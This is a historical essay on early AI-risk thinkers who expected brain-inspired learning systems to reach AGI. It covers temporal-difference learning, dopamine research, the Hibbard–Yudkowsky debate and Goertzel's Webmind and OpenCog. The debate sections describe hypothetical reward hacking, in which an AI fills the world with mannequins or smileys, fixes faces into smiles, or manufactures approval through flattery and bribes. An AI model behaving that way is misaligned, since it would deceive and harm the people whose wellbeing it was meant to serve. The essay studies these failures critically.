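# Early AI-risk figures who expected brain-inspired learning systems to reach AGI

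## The people, the ideas and the state of AI before 2012

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means a machine able to do roughly the range of cognitive tasks people can do. Between about 2000 and 2012 a small community of programmers, philosophers and amateurs argued in public that such a machine might be a catastrophe for humanity. Most of them did not expect it to come out of neural networks, or out of any system that mainly learns from experience. A few people in or near the community did:

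- Bill Hibbard, who worked on scientific visualisation at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, argued in *Super-intelligent Machines* (2001) that learning is essential to intelligence and that machines should learn with human happiness as their reward.
- Shane Legg, a machine-learning researcher who had moved to a neuroscience unit in London, put the likeliest date for human-level AGI at about 2025 in *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING* (2009), a post on his blog.
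- Demis Hassabis, a former video-game designer at the same unit, took a neuroscience doctorate to look for algorithms that AGI could use, and founded the company DeepMind with Legg and Mustafa Suleyman in 2010.
- Ben Goertzel shared the interest in learning and in building early, but his OpenCog system was a hybrid, with logic and program learning at its centre.

### The Singularity Institute and its neighbours

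The community's main institution was the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. Eliezer Yudkowsky founded it with Brian and Sabine Atkins on 27 July 2000, according to Timelines' *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, a volunteer-made chronology. The institute became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in January 2013. The community used "singularity" to mean the point at which machines smarter than people start to set the pace of technical progress.

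MIRI now campaigns to stop AI development, but it says its founding goal was to accelerate progress towards smarter-than-human AI. It dates to 2000–2003 Yudkowsky's realisation that such a machine's values would be a problem in their own right. Some concern about goals was present early on, though, as the mission in the institute's tax filings for 2000 to 2006 was to "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence". "Friendly AI" was Yudkowsky's term for a superhuman AI whose goals are reliably good for people, and in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Yudkowsky (2001) set out the design features and cognitive architecture he thought it would need. The other half of the early programme was "seed AI", which the institute defined, in a notice that the Foresight Institute posted as *Singularity Institute receives tax-exempt status*, as AI designed to understand and modify itself. The founders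 therefore meant to build a program whose inner workings its makers, and eventually the program itself, would understand.

By 2010 the Singularity Institute had stopped trying to build AGI. Goertzel (2010) wrote in *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)* that the institute's research group was doing no practical AGI work because its members thought that building AGI without a safe design would probably kill everyone. Goertzel was not a neutral observer. He had held the title of director of research at the institute while it helped to fund OpenCog, and he gave up the title after the institute lost interest in the project.

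Much of the arguing took place on mailing lists that began before the institute did. Yudkowsky's Singularitarian list started in March 1999 and SL4 (for "Shock Level Four") in February 2000. His blog posts later became the seed material for LessWrong, a community site that opened in February 2009. From 2006 to 2012 the institute also ran the Singularity Summit, a yearly conference that began at Stanford. Goertzel, who spoke there, praised the institute for also inviting speakers who disagreed with it. Hassabis presented his plans at the 2010 Summit.

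The academic wing was in Oxford, where the philosopher Nick Bostrom directed the Future of Humanity Institute from its founding in 2005. Legg moved between all these circles. After his doctorate he won a prize of 10,000 Canadian dollars from the Canadian branch of the Singularity Institute, and he gave a seminar in Oxford that the university advertised as *What can the architecture of the brain teach us about artificial intelligence?*. The audiences were small. *Halloween nightmare scenario, early 2020's* (Wood, 2009) reports that about 50 people came to Legg's talk on machine superintelligence in London on Halloween 2009.

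### Three ways of using a brain

"Brain-inspired" covers several quite different plans, so people in these debates often misunderstood each other. The neuroscientist David Marr had provided a way to distinguish the plans.

Marr proposed describing an information-processing system at three levels: the problem it solves, the algorithm it uses, and the physical parts that carry out the algorithm. His example, summarised in the University of Edinburgh's *Marr's Levels of Analysis*, was a cash register. The problem is addition, with its rules (for example, adding zero changes nothing and order doesn't matter). The algorithm is to add the least significant digits first and carry when the sum exceeds nine. The physical parts are wires and transistors. A child adding with a pencil uses the same algorithm without transistors. Marr thought that anatomy and physiology alone would never explain why neurons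 in the visual system behave as they do, much as no one could learn what addition is from the cash register's wiring diagram.

With that in hand, here are the plans.

Whole-brain emulation would copy the brain at the physical level, by scanning a particular brain in fine detail and running the copy in software. Nobody would need to understand how the brain thinks, but the scan would have to capture whatever matters, and the computer would have to be large enough to run the copy. The closest projects around 2010, Blue Brain in Lausanne and IBM's SyNAPSE, modelled brain tissue or brain-like circuits in general rather than any one person's brain. Hassabis told an interviewer for the Kurzweil Library's *A new blueprint for artificial general intelligence* (2010) that he thought AGI by such methods was at least 50 years away.

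Another approach is to borrow the brain's algorithms without copying its hardware, as Hassabis planned to do. His field was systems neuroscience, which studies what the brain's large circuits compute rather than the chemistry of single cells. He expected to run what he found there on silicon, in a form that might look nothing like the original. But Marr had already noted in *From Computational Theory to Psychology and Neurophysiology* (1976) that the best algorithm depends partly on the mechanisms available. An algorithm that suits slow, noisy neurons may not suit a fast digital chip, so anyone borrowing from the brain has to check each one.

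The loosest plan borrows only the brain's division of labour. The designer takes from neuroscience or psychology a list of the jobs a mind has to do and some idea of how the parts feed into each other, then does each job with whatever method works. This is closest to Marr's top level of analysis. Even people with no enthusiasm for brain-like AI did some of this. In *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence*, Yudkowsky (2002) described intelligence as a system of many interdependent, specialised processes, though he started from evolutionary psychology rather than diagrams of brain circuits.

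Legg mixed the last two plans. He wanted to take the brain's method of learning from reward more or less as it was. For the cortex, the folded outer sheet that handles perception and thought, he expected the brain to supply only the slot, with machine-learning methods filling it. Risk writers came to use "neuromorphic AI" for both sorts of borrowing, in contrast to emulation. (Engineers use the same word for brain-like chips, which causes some confusion in the older texts.)

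### Learning from reward

The best case for borrowing the brain's algorithms was reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to get more of a numerical reward. At each step it takes an action, receives a reward and moves to a new state. Rewards often come late, so it can be hard to tell which actions led to them. Researchers call this the credit assignment problem. A chess player who loses on move 40 may have made the mistake on move 12, and the result alone doesn't show which move was wrong.

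In 1972, the psychologists Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner proposed that animals learn in proportion to surprise, the gap between the outcome they expected and the one they got. An effect called blocking supports this. An animal that already expects food after a tone learns little about a light added alongside the tone, because the food is no longer a surprise.

Temporal-difference (TD) learning carries the idea through time. Starkweather and Uchida trace it to the computer scientist Richard Sutton's work of 1988. The program keeps an estimate V of how much future reward to expect from each state, and it does not wait for the final outcome before correcting that estimate. It corrects each prediction by the next one:

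error = r + γ · V(next) − V(now)

Here r is the reward on this step, and γ (gamma) is a discount between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The sum of the first two terms is a slightly better-informed guess at what V(now) should have been, and the program moves V(now) a fraction α of the way towards it.

Suppose a tone comes on, then a light, then a drop of juice worth 1, after which the trial ends. The values of the tone and the light both start at zero, with γ = 0.9 and α = 0.5.

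| Trial | Error going from tone to light | V(tone) afterwards | Error when juice arrives | V(light) afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.45 | 0.225 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.875 |
| Many | 0 | 0.9 | 0 | 1 |

On the first trial the program learns only about the light, since only the light came just before the juice. On the second trial the light already has value, so the tone before it gains value too, even though juice never directly followed the tone. Each further trial extends the value back by one more step.

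After many trials, the juice produces no error, because 1 + 0 − 1 = 0. If the experimenter withholds it, the error is 0 + 0 − 1 = −1. If the tone arrives during a resting state that predicts nothing, it produces an error of 0 + 0.9 × 0.9 − 0 = 0.81.

### The dopamine finding

In the 1990s Wolfram Schultz and his colleagues recorded from midbrain neurons that release dopamine, and found these same three results. According to LibreTexts' *Dopamine and Temporal Difference Reinforcement Learning*, the neurons at first fire a burst when an animal gets a reward. Once the animal has learned that a tone predicts the reward, they fire at the tone instead of the reward. If the reward then fails to come, their firing dips when it was due.

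Researchers had mostly associated dopamine with pleasure or movement. In the mid-1990s, Read Montague, Peter Dayan and Andrew Barto proposed that it carries the temporal-difference (TD) error. Dayan and Montague then made the case with Schultz in *A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward* (1997), which spelled out what a brain would need to do this: a measure of reward, a signal for the change in predicted value, a place to add the two, and a way to deliver the sum to the sites where learning occurs. In 2005, Hannah Bayer and Paul Glimcher tested the idea more strictly by comparing measured firing rates with the errors a model predicted.

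This looked very encouraging to someone who wanted to build AGI from learning. Computer scientists had drawn on animal psychology to devise an algorithm, without access to these recordings, and neuroscientists then found it in the brain. Niv's 2009 tutorial for a machine-learning conference, *The Neuroscience of Reinforcement Learning*, treated this as a complete account at all of Marr's levels: the problem is to predict future reward, the algorithm is TD learning, and the hardware is dopamine acting on connections between the cortex and the basal ganglia, a group of structures deep in the brain.

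The brain seemed to use a second method as well. A rat moderately trained to press a lever for food will press less once the food has been paired with illness, but a rat with long training keeps pressing for food it no longer wants. Nathaniel Daw, Yael Niv and Dayan (2005) explained the difference by proposing two systems. The "model-free" system looks up stored TD values, which is quick but slow to adapt. The "model-based" system works out consequences from a learned picture of the world, which takes more computing but responds to a change at once. On their account, the brain relies on whichever system's predictions are more certain at the time.

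This work settled some questions about how animals learn to predict rewards in simple tasks. Niv told her audience that the evidence could not yet decide between two common variants of the algorithm, because results from monkeys supported one and results from rats supported the other. She also said that the field was "still in the dark" about networks of neurons in general. Nothing comparable existed for the cortex. Neuroscience and AI have continued to exchange ideas since then. *An introduction to reinforcement learning for neuroscience* (Jensen, 2023) cites evidence from 2020 that dopamine may encode a whole distribution of possible rewards, an idea that deep-learning researchers had made popular first.

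### Neural networks from 2006 to 2012

A neural network is a stack of layers of simple units, with adjustable connection strengths between them. Backpropagation, the usual training method, compares the network's output with the right answer and passes the correction back through the layers. This worked badly in practice for networks with many layers, and by the early 2000s many researchers had moved to methods with tidier mathematics, such as support vector machines.

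Geoffrey Hinton, Simon Osindero and Yee-Whye Teh offered a way around the problem in *A Fast Learning Algorithm for Deep Belief Nets* (2006). They trained one layer at a time. The bottom layer learned the regularities in the raw data, without labels. Its outputs became the data for the next layer, which learned regularities among those regularities, and so on up the stack. They then used labels to adjust all the layers together. Such a stack is called a deep belief network, and it was the leading form of deep learning until about 2011.

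The first results were good but modest. On a standard test of handwritten digits, the network had no built-in knowledge of images and made errors on 1.25 per cent of digits, against 1.4 per cent for a support vector machine. In 2011 Frank Seide, Gang Li and Dong Yu at Microsoft cut the word error rate for speech recognition on recorded telephone conversations from 27.4 to 18.5 per cent. The same year a group at IDSIA, the Swiss institute where Legg had done his doctoral work, won a contest in recognising German traffic signs by getting 99.46 per cent right, slightly above the average of the human testers.

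Graphics cards made much of this possible. Legg reported at the end of 2009 that they sped up the training of large deep belief networks about a hundredfold. This was roughly in line with the speedup of up to 70 times that Rajat Raina, Anand Madhavan and Andrew Ng had published that year.

But each of these systems did only one job, using data that people had prepared for it. None could hold a conversation or learn a new game from the screen. Hassabis complained in 2010 that no good machine-learning algorithm went from perception to abstract ideas, such as what a city is. He considered HMAX, a model of the visual system from Tomaso Poggio's laboratory at MIT, the state of the art in object recognition. The 2010 and 2011 winners of the ImageNet contest, in which programs sorted photographs into a thousand categories, still relied on image features designed by hand.

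It was therefore reasonable for most AI researchers to see these systems as useful for pattern recognition and no more. Hibbard wrote in 2001 that many in the field had already turned from rule-based systems to neural networks and other learning machines. Few researchers thought this would lead to AGI, for social as well as technical reasons. Legg said that many people over the years had told him reinforcement learning had nothing to do with AGI, and that most AGI researchers he knew left the term "AGI" out of their papers for fear of looking like cranks. His evidence is anecdotal and he had a side in the argument, but Niv also told a room of machine-learning specialists that few in their field knew about the dopamine findings. Knowing the neuroscience did not guarantee agreement, either. When Carl Shulman, a writer on AI risk, pressed Legg on his forecast, he pointed out that Josh Tenenbaum,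 an MIT scientist expert in both AI and the brain, disagreed with it very strongly. Legg replied that he hoped Tenenbaum was right.

The period ends in the autumn of 2012, when Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Hinton won that year's ImageNet contest with a deep network. The network's five best guesses missed the right answer on 15.3 per cent of the test images, against 26.2 per cent for the runner-up. They had trained all its layers together by backpropagation, rather than building a deep belief network, using two graphics cards and over a million labelled photographs. The last Singularity Summit took place that October.

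## Bill Hibbard's case for machines that learn their values, and the replies to it

In 2001, eleven years before a deep network won the ImageNet contest, Hibbard proposed that a superhuman machine should learn its values as well as its abilities. Ray Kurzweil, the inventor and forecaster, had predicted intelligent machines in about 30 years. Hibbard thought this too optimistic and expected them within about 100. But he thought machines far more intelligent than people would follow soon after, because the first intelligent machines would help with their own engineering. He pictured one or a few of these minds running on the internet's servers, in constant contact with everyone, where they would be well placed to get whatever they wanted.

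### The proposal of 2001

The best-known answer to dangerous robots was Isaac Asimov's Laws of Robotics, the first of which forbids a robot to harm a human being. Hibbard objected that laws are always ambiguous, so somebody has to judge how they apply. His *Emotions Versus Laws as the Keys to the Ethical Design* (2002) argues that there is no safeguard if the machine judges its own case, and that if people judge it, the complexity of the machine's problems will overwhelm them.

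He wanted to work on the machine's motives instead. An animal learns because some outcomes feel good and others feel bad, and Hibbard took emotions to be the brain's way of marking which are which. A designer could therefore choose a machine's emotions, in two steps:

1. Train fairly simple machines to recognise happiness and unhappiness in people's faces, voices and body language.
2. Build the finished recogniser into a much more capable machine as its source of reward, positive when people are happy and negative when they are unhappy.

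In the temporal-difference formula, the recogniser supplies the reward, r. The machine learns the rest, including how to predict which actions will make people happy later.

Hibbard saw some of the problems with choosing a reward. If the reward is average happiness and three people score 8, 8 and 2, the third person's death raises the average from 6 to 8. He therefore wanted the machine to care about people as a mother cares about her children, putting the most effort into those who need it most. He also ruled out any reward for the machine's own interests, since nobody would be able to follow its thinking well enough to spot a conflict with ours.

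### How much of this came from the brain

Hibbard began by arguing that people will eventually learn to build minds because brains explain minds. Injuries, scans and electrical stimulation all tie particular mental abilities to particular parts of the brain, and he thought these links would be an absurd coincidence if brains did not explain minds. This argument would support any route to machine intelligence, including logic-based ones.

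Hibbard's case for learning was more specific, and he made it most fully in his 2002 paper. Neuroscientists had a model of how the basal ganglia learn from rewards that follow soon and at a predictable time, but it left open the credit assignment problem, which is how the brain works out which action led to a reward, for longer delays. Hibbard suggested that consciousness solves this problem by simulation. A person who thinks back over a lost chess game recalls the bad move and the defeat within seconds of each other, close enough for the known mechanism to connect them. The basal ganglia model came from published neuroscience, but the role of consciousness was Hibbard's own conjecture, and he offered no experiment to support it.

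By 2004 Hibbard had turned this into a sketch of a design. *Reinforcement Learning as a Context for Integrating AI Research* describes a brain as many learning processes that feed into each other, each with its own inputs, outputs and reward. Some processes are rewarded only for predicting the next sensory input. One of these might learn how the view changes as the body moves, and so build a three-dimensional picture of its surroundings, which other processes then use to get food or avoid harm. Existing AI research would supply the starting assumptions for each process, such as what vision researchers already knew about images. Hibbard admitted that reinforcement learning had matched people only on narrow problems, and guessed that the right arrangement of learning and memory processes might be what was missing.

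None of this committed him to neural networks. Hibbard (2006), in a message to the SL4 mailing list, said he had chosen reinforcement learning as his model partly because it was open-ended and he did not know much about how brains work. He also counted evolution and the scientific method as examples of reinforcement learning. He said he had never claimed artificial neural networks were adequate for intelligence, and that networks without feedback "certainly" were not. In Marr's terms, he took the problem from the brain but did not specify an algorithm. The website of his project at the university's Space Science and Engineering Center described his approach as looking for connections between neuroscience and computer science, which is about right. *Götterdämmerung* (Hibbard 2001), the online draft of his 2002 book *Super-Intelligent Machines*, has one chapter on brain science out of sixteen.

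Hibbard expected AGI to come from brain-like learning, but he did not foresee deep learning. His view was also hard to test because he did not specify the algorithm. Yudkowsky complained that if anyone named something reinforcement learning lacked, Hibbard would say it had always been part of reinforcement learning.

### The revision of 2004

The 2001 recogniser stopped learning once it was built in. In 2004 Hibbard decided this was unsafe, because the world would change, especially once it contained intelligent machines. He wanted two sets of learning processes to run side by side. One would learn to recognise people and their happiness, and would be rewarded when the people it currently recognised agreed with it. The other would learn how to act, and would be rewarded for happiness as judged by the first. In this way, people would keep correcting the recogniser for as long as the machine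 ran.

This is circular, because the recogniser determines who counts as a person, and only those people's agreement can correct it. If it wrongly left some people out, their protests would not count as disagreement.

In *The Ethics and Politics of Super-Intelligent Machines*, Hibbard (2005) also changed what the reward should measure. He proposed long-term life satisfaction, with a discount setting that gives heavy weight to the distant future, so that the machine would not pander to immediate pleasure. Borrowing from the philosopher John Rawls, he wanted the machine to do most for the least happy people. The dead should continue to count at the lowest possible score, so that the machine would gain nothing by killing miserable people.

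The last two rules conflict if taken literally. After the first death, the lowest score stays at the minimum permanently, and nothing the machine does for the living can raise it. Hibbard noticed a similar problem with living people whom nothing could console, but he wrote only that machines should avoid it. He regarded such details as political questions for an educated public to settle, and he devoted much of his effort to arguing for regulation of machine values. He thought that without it, corporations would build machines to value profit and governments would build them to value military power.

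### Mannequins, tanks and smiley faces

Yudkowsky thought the problem went beyond the details of Hibbard's proposal. In May 2003 he told Hibbard on SL4 that a drug could satisfy a reward for happy faces and voices, and so could "quintillions of tiny little micromachined mannequins". He argued that the machine would seem to work as long as it lacked the power to replace people with mannequins, or calculated that it would lose a fight with humans.

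Hibbard (2003) replied the next day that this described a crude reflex rather than an intelligent mind. A baby loves its mother because of simple things such as warmth, milk and smiles, and as the baby learns, those values become attached to a rich understanding of who she is. Hibbard said the sound of happiness in his wife's voice moved him, but he had never been tempted to replace her with a doll and a tape recording.

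It's an appealing answer, but people are a doubtful example. One reader pointed out in a later discussion that people look at pornography, drink diet cola and watch *Friends* for the company, and that knowing these are substitutes doesn't stop people from wanting them. Another noted that evolution gave babies a lot of machinery for turning simple rewards into love, and nobody knew how to build it.

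The argument came to a head in June 2006, when Yudkowsky circulated a draft chapter for *Global Catastrophic Risks*, a book edited by Nick Bostrom. He quoted Hibbard's two steps as an example of technical failure and asked whether the galaxy would "end up tiled with tiny molecular pictures of smiley-faces". Hibbard protested. Yudkowsky (2006) replied in a message headed *Re: Two draft papers* that the editors wanted him to name people who held the views he attacked, and that he had looked for a statement in a peer-reviewed AI journal. The source fit that description poorly, since it appeared in a computer-graphics periodical and Hibbard had introduced it as a column summarising a book draft.

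Yudkowsky put a story about tanks next to the quotation. In the fuller version he gave in *Magical Categories* in August 2008, the US Army wanted a neural network to spot camouflaged tanks. Researchers took 100 photographs of tanks among trees and 100 of trees alone. They trained the network on half of each set, and it then classified all the remaining photographs correctly. But when the Pentagon tested it, it did no better than chance. The researchers had photographed the tanks on cloudy days and the empty forest on sunny days, so the network had learned to recognise the weather. Their test could not have caught this, because the photographs they held back had the same flaw.

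Yudkowsky said he had never found an original source and that the story might not be true. Readers who searched for one didn't find it either. They found versions in which the cause was the exposure of the film instead of the weather, and other details varied too, as they do in urban legends. The story is therefore no evidence about what neural networks did in practice, but it does describe a real problem: a system that succeeds on its training examples may fail on examples that differ from them.

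Hibbard (2006), in *Reply to AIRisk*, called the smiley scenario self-contradictory because it supposed a machine intelligent enough to control the galaxy but not intelligent enough to tell a tiny smiley from a human face, which he said even a simple neural network could learn to do. He also denied proposing anything like the army's network.

Yudkowsky agreed that the machine could tell the pictures apart, but wrote on 12 June 2006 that this was beside the point. A machine can see that two pictures differ by comparing them, but to decide whether both should count as smiles, it needs to know what somebody wanted the word to cover, which the pictures don't show.

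### What the labels leave open

A shortened version of Yudkowsky's example shows the difficulty. A person has labelled only the first four items, which are the training data. The last three turn up later. The right-hand columns show how three possible concepts would sort all seven. The third concept and the last item introduce a second objection by Yudkowsky.

| Item | Label | "A smiling human face" | "Anything smile-shaped" | "A happy person" |
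|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smiling woman | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Smiling child | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Frowning man | no | no | no | no |
| Boat | no | no | no | no |
| Smiling stranger | none | yes | yes | yes |
| Molecular smiley | none | no | yes | no |
| Face wired into a permanent smile | none | yes | yes | no |

All three concepts fit the labels perfectly, and so do countless others. They differ only in how they classify things that did not exist during training, because the machine was then too weak to make them. A powerful machine that had learned the second concept would make smileys. One that had learned the first would not, but it could still get its reward by fixing people's faces in a smile. Yudkowsky's point was that even a perfect recogniser of human smiles would not save the 2001 plan.

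Yudkowsky also counted the possible concepts. A strip of three pixels, each black or white, can form 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 images. A concept sorts those images into yes and no, so there are 2⁸ = 256 concepts. Labelling an image rules out half of the remaining concepts. After five labels, 2³ = 8 concepts still fit, and exactly half of them classify any given unlabelled image as yes, so the labels alone give no reason to lean either way. His own example was an image of 256 by 256 pixels, or 65,536 in total, which allows 2^65,536 possible images and 2^(2^65,536) concepts. That is too many for any practical number of labels to narrow down meaningfully.

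Inductive bias, a learner's built-in preference for some concepts over others, makes learning possible. One reader objected that by Yudkowsky's reasoning no network could ever learn anything, yet networks often do, probably because they favor simpler concepts. Another answered that simplicity doesn't settle whether a network trained on the photographs learns to recognize tanks or clouds. Yudkowsky had already said that learning is almost entirely a matter of bias, so the first objection doesn't quite address his position. But it does show the limits of counting the concepts that fit the labels. Something other than the labels must pick the concept, and the count can't be used to predict how often that will be the one people had in mind.

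Hibbard proposed to solve the classification problem through human consensus. People agree on what words cover well enough to understand each other, and nearly everyone agrees that a molecular smiley is not a human. Hibbard argued that a sufficiently intelligent machine, rewarded for agreeing with people about categories, will learn to sort things as they do. He granted that people disagree about borderline cases and did not expect the machine to match everybody.

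Yudkowsky saw no relevant difference between this version and the 2001 one, because the machine could now fill the galaxy with tiny speakers chirping their approval. This is a fair objection to the reward, but it doesn't address Hibbard's claim about learning, since a machine that understood human agreement perfectly well might still find it easier to manufacture than to earn.

Hibbard also asked whether Yudkowsky's objection was that reinforcement learning would fail at intelligence or at friendliness. Yudkowsky said he was discussing friendliness, but did not think reinforcement learning was enough for intelligence either. Hibbard answered that in that case there was nothing to fear from it. He did repudiate the fixed recogniser, and said he would intervene if anyone set out to build a superintelligence from the 2001 article. But he did not think anyone could prove that a machine would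 stay friendly for ever, and he was content with a design that made it more likely. Yudkowsky offered to add a footnote and a link to Hibbard's reply.

### Shane Legg's comment

When Yudkowsky returned to the dispute in *Magical Categories*, Legg took a position between him and Hibbard. Legg disliked the post's tone but agreed that rewarding a machine for happy faces was a bad idea, since the goal was too shallow to capture what its designers meant. However, he thought Hibbard was right about something more basic. Legg considered the ability to form reliable deep abstractions a key to intelligence, perhaps the key, and thought the layered structure of the cortex gave the brain this ability. He expected a superintelligent machine to have it to a very high degree. Such a machine might still turn the world into happy faces if that was its goal, he argued, but it wouldn't do so by confusing smiling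 faces with happy people.

Yudkowsky replied that there is no single deep abstraction for a given thing. An apple, for example, is a red object, a product of evolution and an economic good. He added that a machine able to tell smiles from happiness would make Hibbard's problem worse, because if its reward were smiles, it would go on pursuing smiles.

Legg then argued that the tank network failed because its makers trained it from scratch on a few photographs that shared one flaw. A superintelligent machine would take in vast amounts of information from many sources, so it would avoid this kind of mistake with common ideas. It would form good models of happiness, wisdom and kindness, even though people cannot define these ideas well. Its makers could then open up its "brain", find those models and connect them to its goals, which Legg suspected would not be "all that hard".

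Yudkowsky doubted that the machine would form the right model. To manage people, it would need to predict what makes them say yes, including bribes, drugs, flattery and bad arguments. It would not need a model of what people would approve of if they knew the facts and had time to reflect, because the people it dealt with would never reach that point. He compared this to a man who believes there is a diamond in a safe he can't open. To predict what the man will do, an observer needs to know about his belief but not whether the diamond exists.

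Legg thought people talk about morality far too often for a machine to overlook it. They argue about it on television, in politics and on the phone with friends who have just broken up with someone, and no one could explain human behaviour without it. He suspected, from what he called intuition, that a superintelligent machine would even work out where human morality was heading, partly by reading everything people had written about it, including that comment thread.

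### Learning a value and having it

Legg and Yudkowsky agreed on more than the tone of the thread suggests. Both thought a superintelligent machine could tell a smiley from a human face, and that it might understand human ethics without caring about it. Legg made the second point explicit for other readers. Hibbard had tended to treat understanding and caring as one, arguing that because a machine would be able to recognise human happiness, rewarding it for that happiness would be safe.

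The distinction came up again in April 2012, in a written debate between Hibbard and Luke Muehlhauser, then executive director of the Singularity Institute. Hibbard argued that any machine intelligent enough to threaten humanity would be intelligent enough to learn human values. He compared values to grammar. Linguists had spent generations writing down the rules of language, with poor results, and programs that learned from large amounts of real text did better. Muehlhauser accepted that the machine could learn human values, but said the hard part was getting it to want to act on them. He compared doing this on the first attempt to making the first atomic bomb explode in the shape of an elephant.

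By then Hibbard had come to think it was a mistake to define an agent's goals only by external rewards, because of problems other researchers had found with such agents. He was working instead on goals defined over the machine's own model of the world. This addresses the objection about chirping speakers better than anything he had said in 2006, since an agent that values a state of the world has less to gain from faking the signal. He said he had no proof of a solution. He and Muehlhauser still had different intuitions about how hard the problem was, and Hibbard thought the greater danger was a machine that knew its owners' values perfectly and served only them.

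### The argument after language models

Language models, which learn from enormous amounts of human writing, gave both sides something new to argue about. A widely read March 2023 post objecting to Yudkowsky's case for doom linked to *Magical Categories*, as did comments from 2024 and 2025 on a post about whether the old warnings over misspecified values had held up.

Readers also began commenting on the old thread again. Yudkowsky had mocked the idea of getting a chess player by training a neural network on winning and losing sequences of moves, as if the word "winning" were enough. Sixteen years after the post, a reader remarked that this had turned out to be possible. The alignment researcher Alex Turner, writing as TurnTrout, said that the "simple little words" Yudkowsky made fun of do work, and that Yudkowsky had been too pessimistic about inductive bias. Turner put the smiley-face case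 to a language model, and it gave the answer a person would want.

Paul Crowley replied that Yudkowsky would have expected this. Training had pushed the model towards answers that human raters score highly, such as a sensible answer about smileys. Nobody had asked it to maximise smiles, and it was not powerful enough to interfere with its own ratings. Crowley's reading assumes that this kind of training produces systems that seek reward, but Turner has long argued that it does not. Another reader thought Yudkowsky's post predicted the opposite of what had happened, because the model should have learned some odd approximation of "what raters like" and produced strange text in new situations. A third said that failing to work out what people like would be a failure of ability, which Yudkowsky never expected from a superintelligence.

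The evidence favours Legg on whether a machine can learn a concept like happiness. He predicted that broad exposure would give a machine good models of ideas that people struggle to define, and language models have them. The learner in Yudkowsky's example had a handful of labelled pictures, and he wrote that solving the problem meant going beyond learning from human-labelled examples. That now looks too strong, at least as a claim about acquiring the concept. But a correct answer to a question about smileys is weak evidence about what a system would do with the power to make them, because a system that cared about people and one that cared about ratings would both give it. Training on human ratings is close to the 2004 plan, in which people's agreement corrects the machine's idea of what is good. Yudkowsky's complaint to Legg applies equally to this training, because people also say yes to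 flattery and to arguments whose flaws they haven't noticed.

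## Ben Goertzel's hybrid designs, from Webmind to OpenCog

Unlike Hibbard, who never settled which algorithms his machine would run, Goertzel was already writing the software for his. A mathematician by training, he published books in the 1990s that described a mind as a collection of patterns that recognise, combine with and change one another. He has tried ever since to turn this idea into a working program. His systems have been called Webmind, Novamente, OpenCog and OpenCog Hyperon, and in all of them several quite different methods work together on the same knowledge.

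Goertzel wanted to build AGI early because he thought delay was dangerous too. In *Ben Goertzel Wants to Build AGI Even FASTER*, an interview for a debate series on AI risk, he told Shapira that he began out of curiosity and came to think beneficial AGI might be the only way to stop humanity from destroying itself. In the late 1990s he hoped to spread AGI across many computers on the internet, partly to keep early systems away from powerful organisations with narrow goals.

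### Webmind, 1997 to 2001

Goertzel's first serious prototype, in 1994, did little except use up the computer's memory. He then decided that the internet could provide the scale he needed, with an ordinary computer acting as a neuron and a powerful one as a whole brain region. He began coding in 1997, started raising money in early 1998, and eventually employed 130 people, 60 of them in Brazil. He told the story in *Waking Up from the Economy of Dreams* (Goertzel, 2001), a week after the company closed.

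The design started out as a fairly brain-like population of many small software agents, and some of its early algorithms imitated the spread of electrical activity between neurons. Goertzel's team found that a small set of agents was not enough, and that running the system across many machines was a big job in itself. In 1999 they began to build specialised modules for reasoning, language, evolutionary learning, and goals and feelings. They took much of the reasoning from Pei Wang, the company's first paid employee, who had his own logic for drawing uncertain conclusions. Goertzel wrote that they "moved further and further away from the brain as a concrete design inspiration."

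Language caused the most trouble. The team tried to have Webmind learn it by extracting patterns from text, but that didn't work very well, so they added databases of rules written by linguists. Language models later learned grammar from text alone, using vastly more text and far more computing power, so Webmind's failure is weak evidence about whether the method could work at a larger scale. Goertzel regarded the hand-written rules as a stopgap. He wanted the system to learn like a child, by acting in a small digital world of files and folders, and to understand human talk by analogy, for example by comparing moving house to moving a file between folders. The money ran out before that part was running.

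Version 0.5, at the start of 2001, was the first to have all the modules working together. It held millions of nodes and billions of links, but it was hundreds of times too slow to teach, and too slow to run the experiments needed to tune its hundreds of interacting settings. The program had more than 750,000 lines, and one of the Brazilian engineers rewrote its most critical parts in about 5,000 lines of a faster language. Goertzel thought this and some other changes would make the system several orders of magnitude faster.

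Webmind closed on 2 April 2001. According to its bankruptcy notice, the company had scheduled completion of an engine with "true human-level intelligence" for mid-2002. Goertzel considered the engine three-quarters finished, but he was in a poor position to know. Nobody had yet taught the system anything, and he had twice before believed it was almost finished, only to find that a large part was missing or needed rewriting.

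Legg worked at Webmind before it closed. Around 2002, Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin, who had led the Brazilian team, were editing a book provisionally called "Real AI", and Goertzel asked friends for a less provocative title. In *Who coined the term "AGI"?*, Goertzel credits Legg with suggesting "Artificial General Intelligence". Legg went on to pursue learning systems, while Goertzel kept the hybrid approach.

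### Novamente, OpenCog and the Singularity Institute

By June 2001, about a dozen former Webmind staff were working on a new venture. Its business plan, posted to the SL4 list as Cognitive Bioscience (2001), proposed selling software for analysing gene and protein data. Goertzel, Pennachin, Wang, Andre Senna and others designed the Novamente Cognition Engine for the AGI work.

Novamente kept Webmind's ideas but organized them differently. Webmind looped through its agents, letting each one act, whereas Novamente put all the knowledge into a single structure and looped through a set of mental processes that acted on it. According to *OpenCog Hyperon* (Goertzel, Bogdanov and colleagues, 2023), this suited ordinary computers better because they keep memory and processing separate. Webmind's design would have suited a machine with many thousands of independent processors.

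In 2008 Goertzel's group released large parts of Novamente as free software under the name OpenCog, with seed funding from Novamente and the Singularity Institute. A biography headed *Ben Goertzel* describes him as the institute's director of research, while he was also acting chief executive of Novamente and oversaw Biomind, a bioinformatics firm. He was therefore spending much of his time building the kind of system that the institute's other members increasingly thought nobody should build yet. OpenCog continued after the institute withdrew its support and Goertzel gave up the title, with Hong Kong as one of its bases.

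### The shared memory

CogPrime, which Goertzel later called PrimeAGI, was his design for a whole mind running on the OpenCog software. The version he and his colleagues worked out between about 2008 and 2014 had the following parts.

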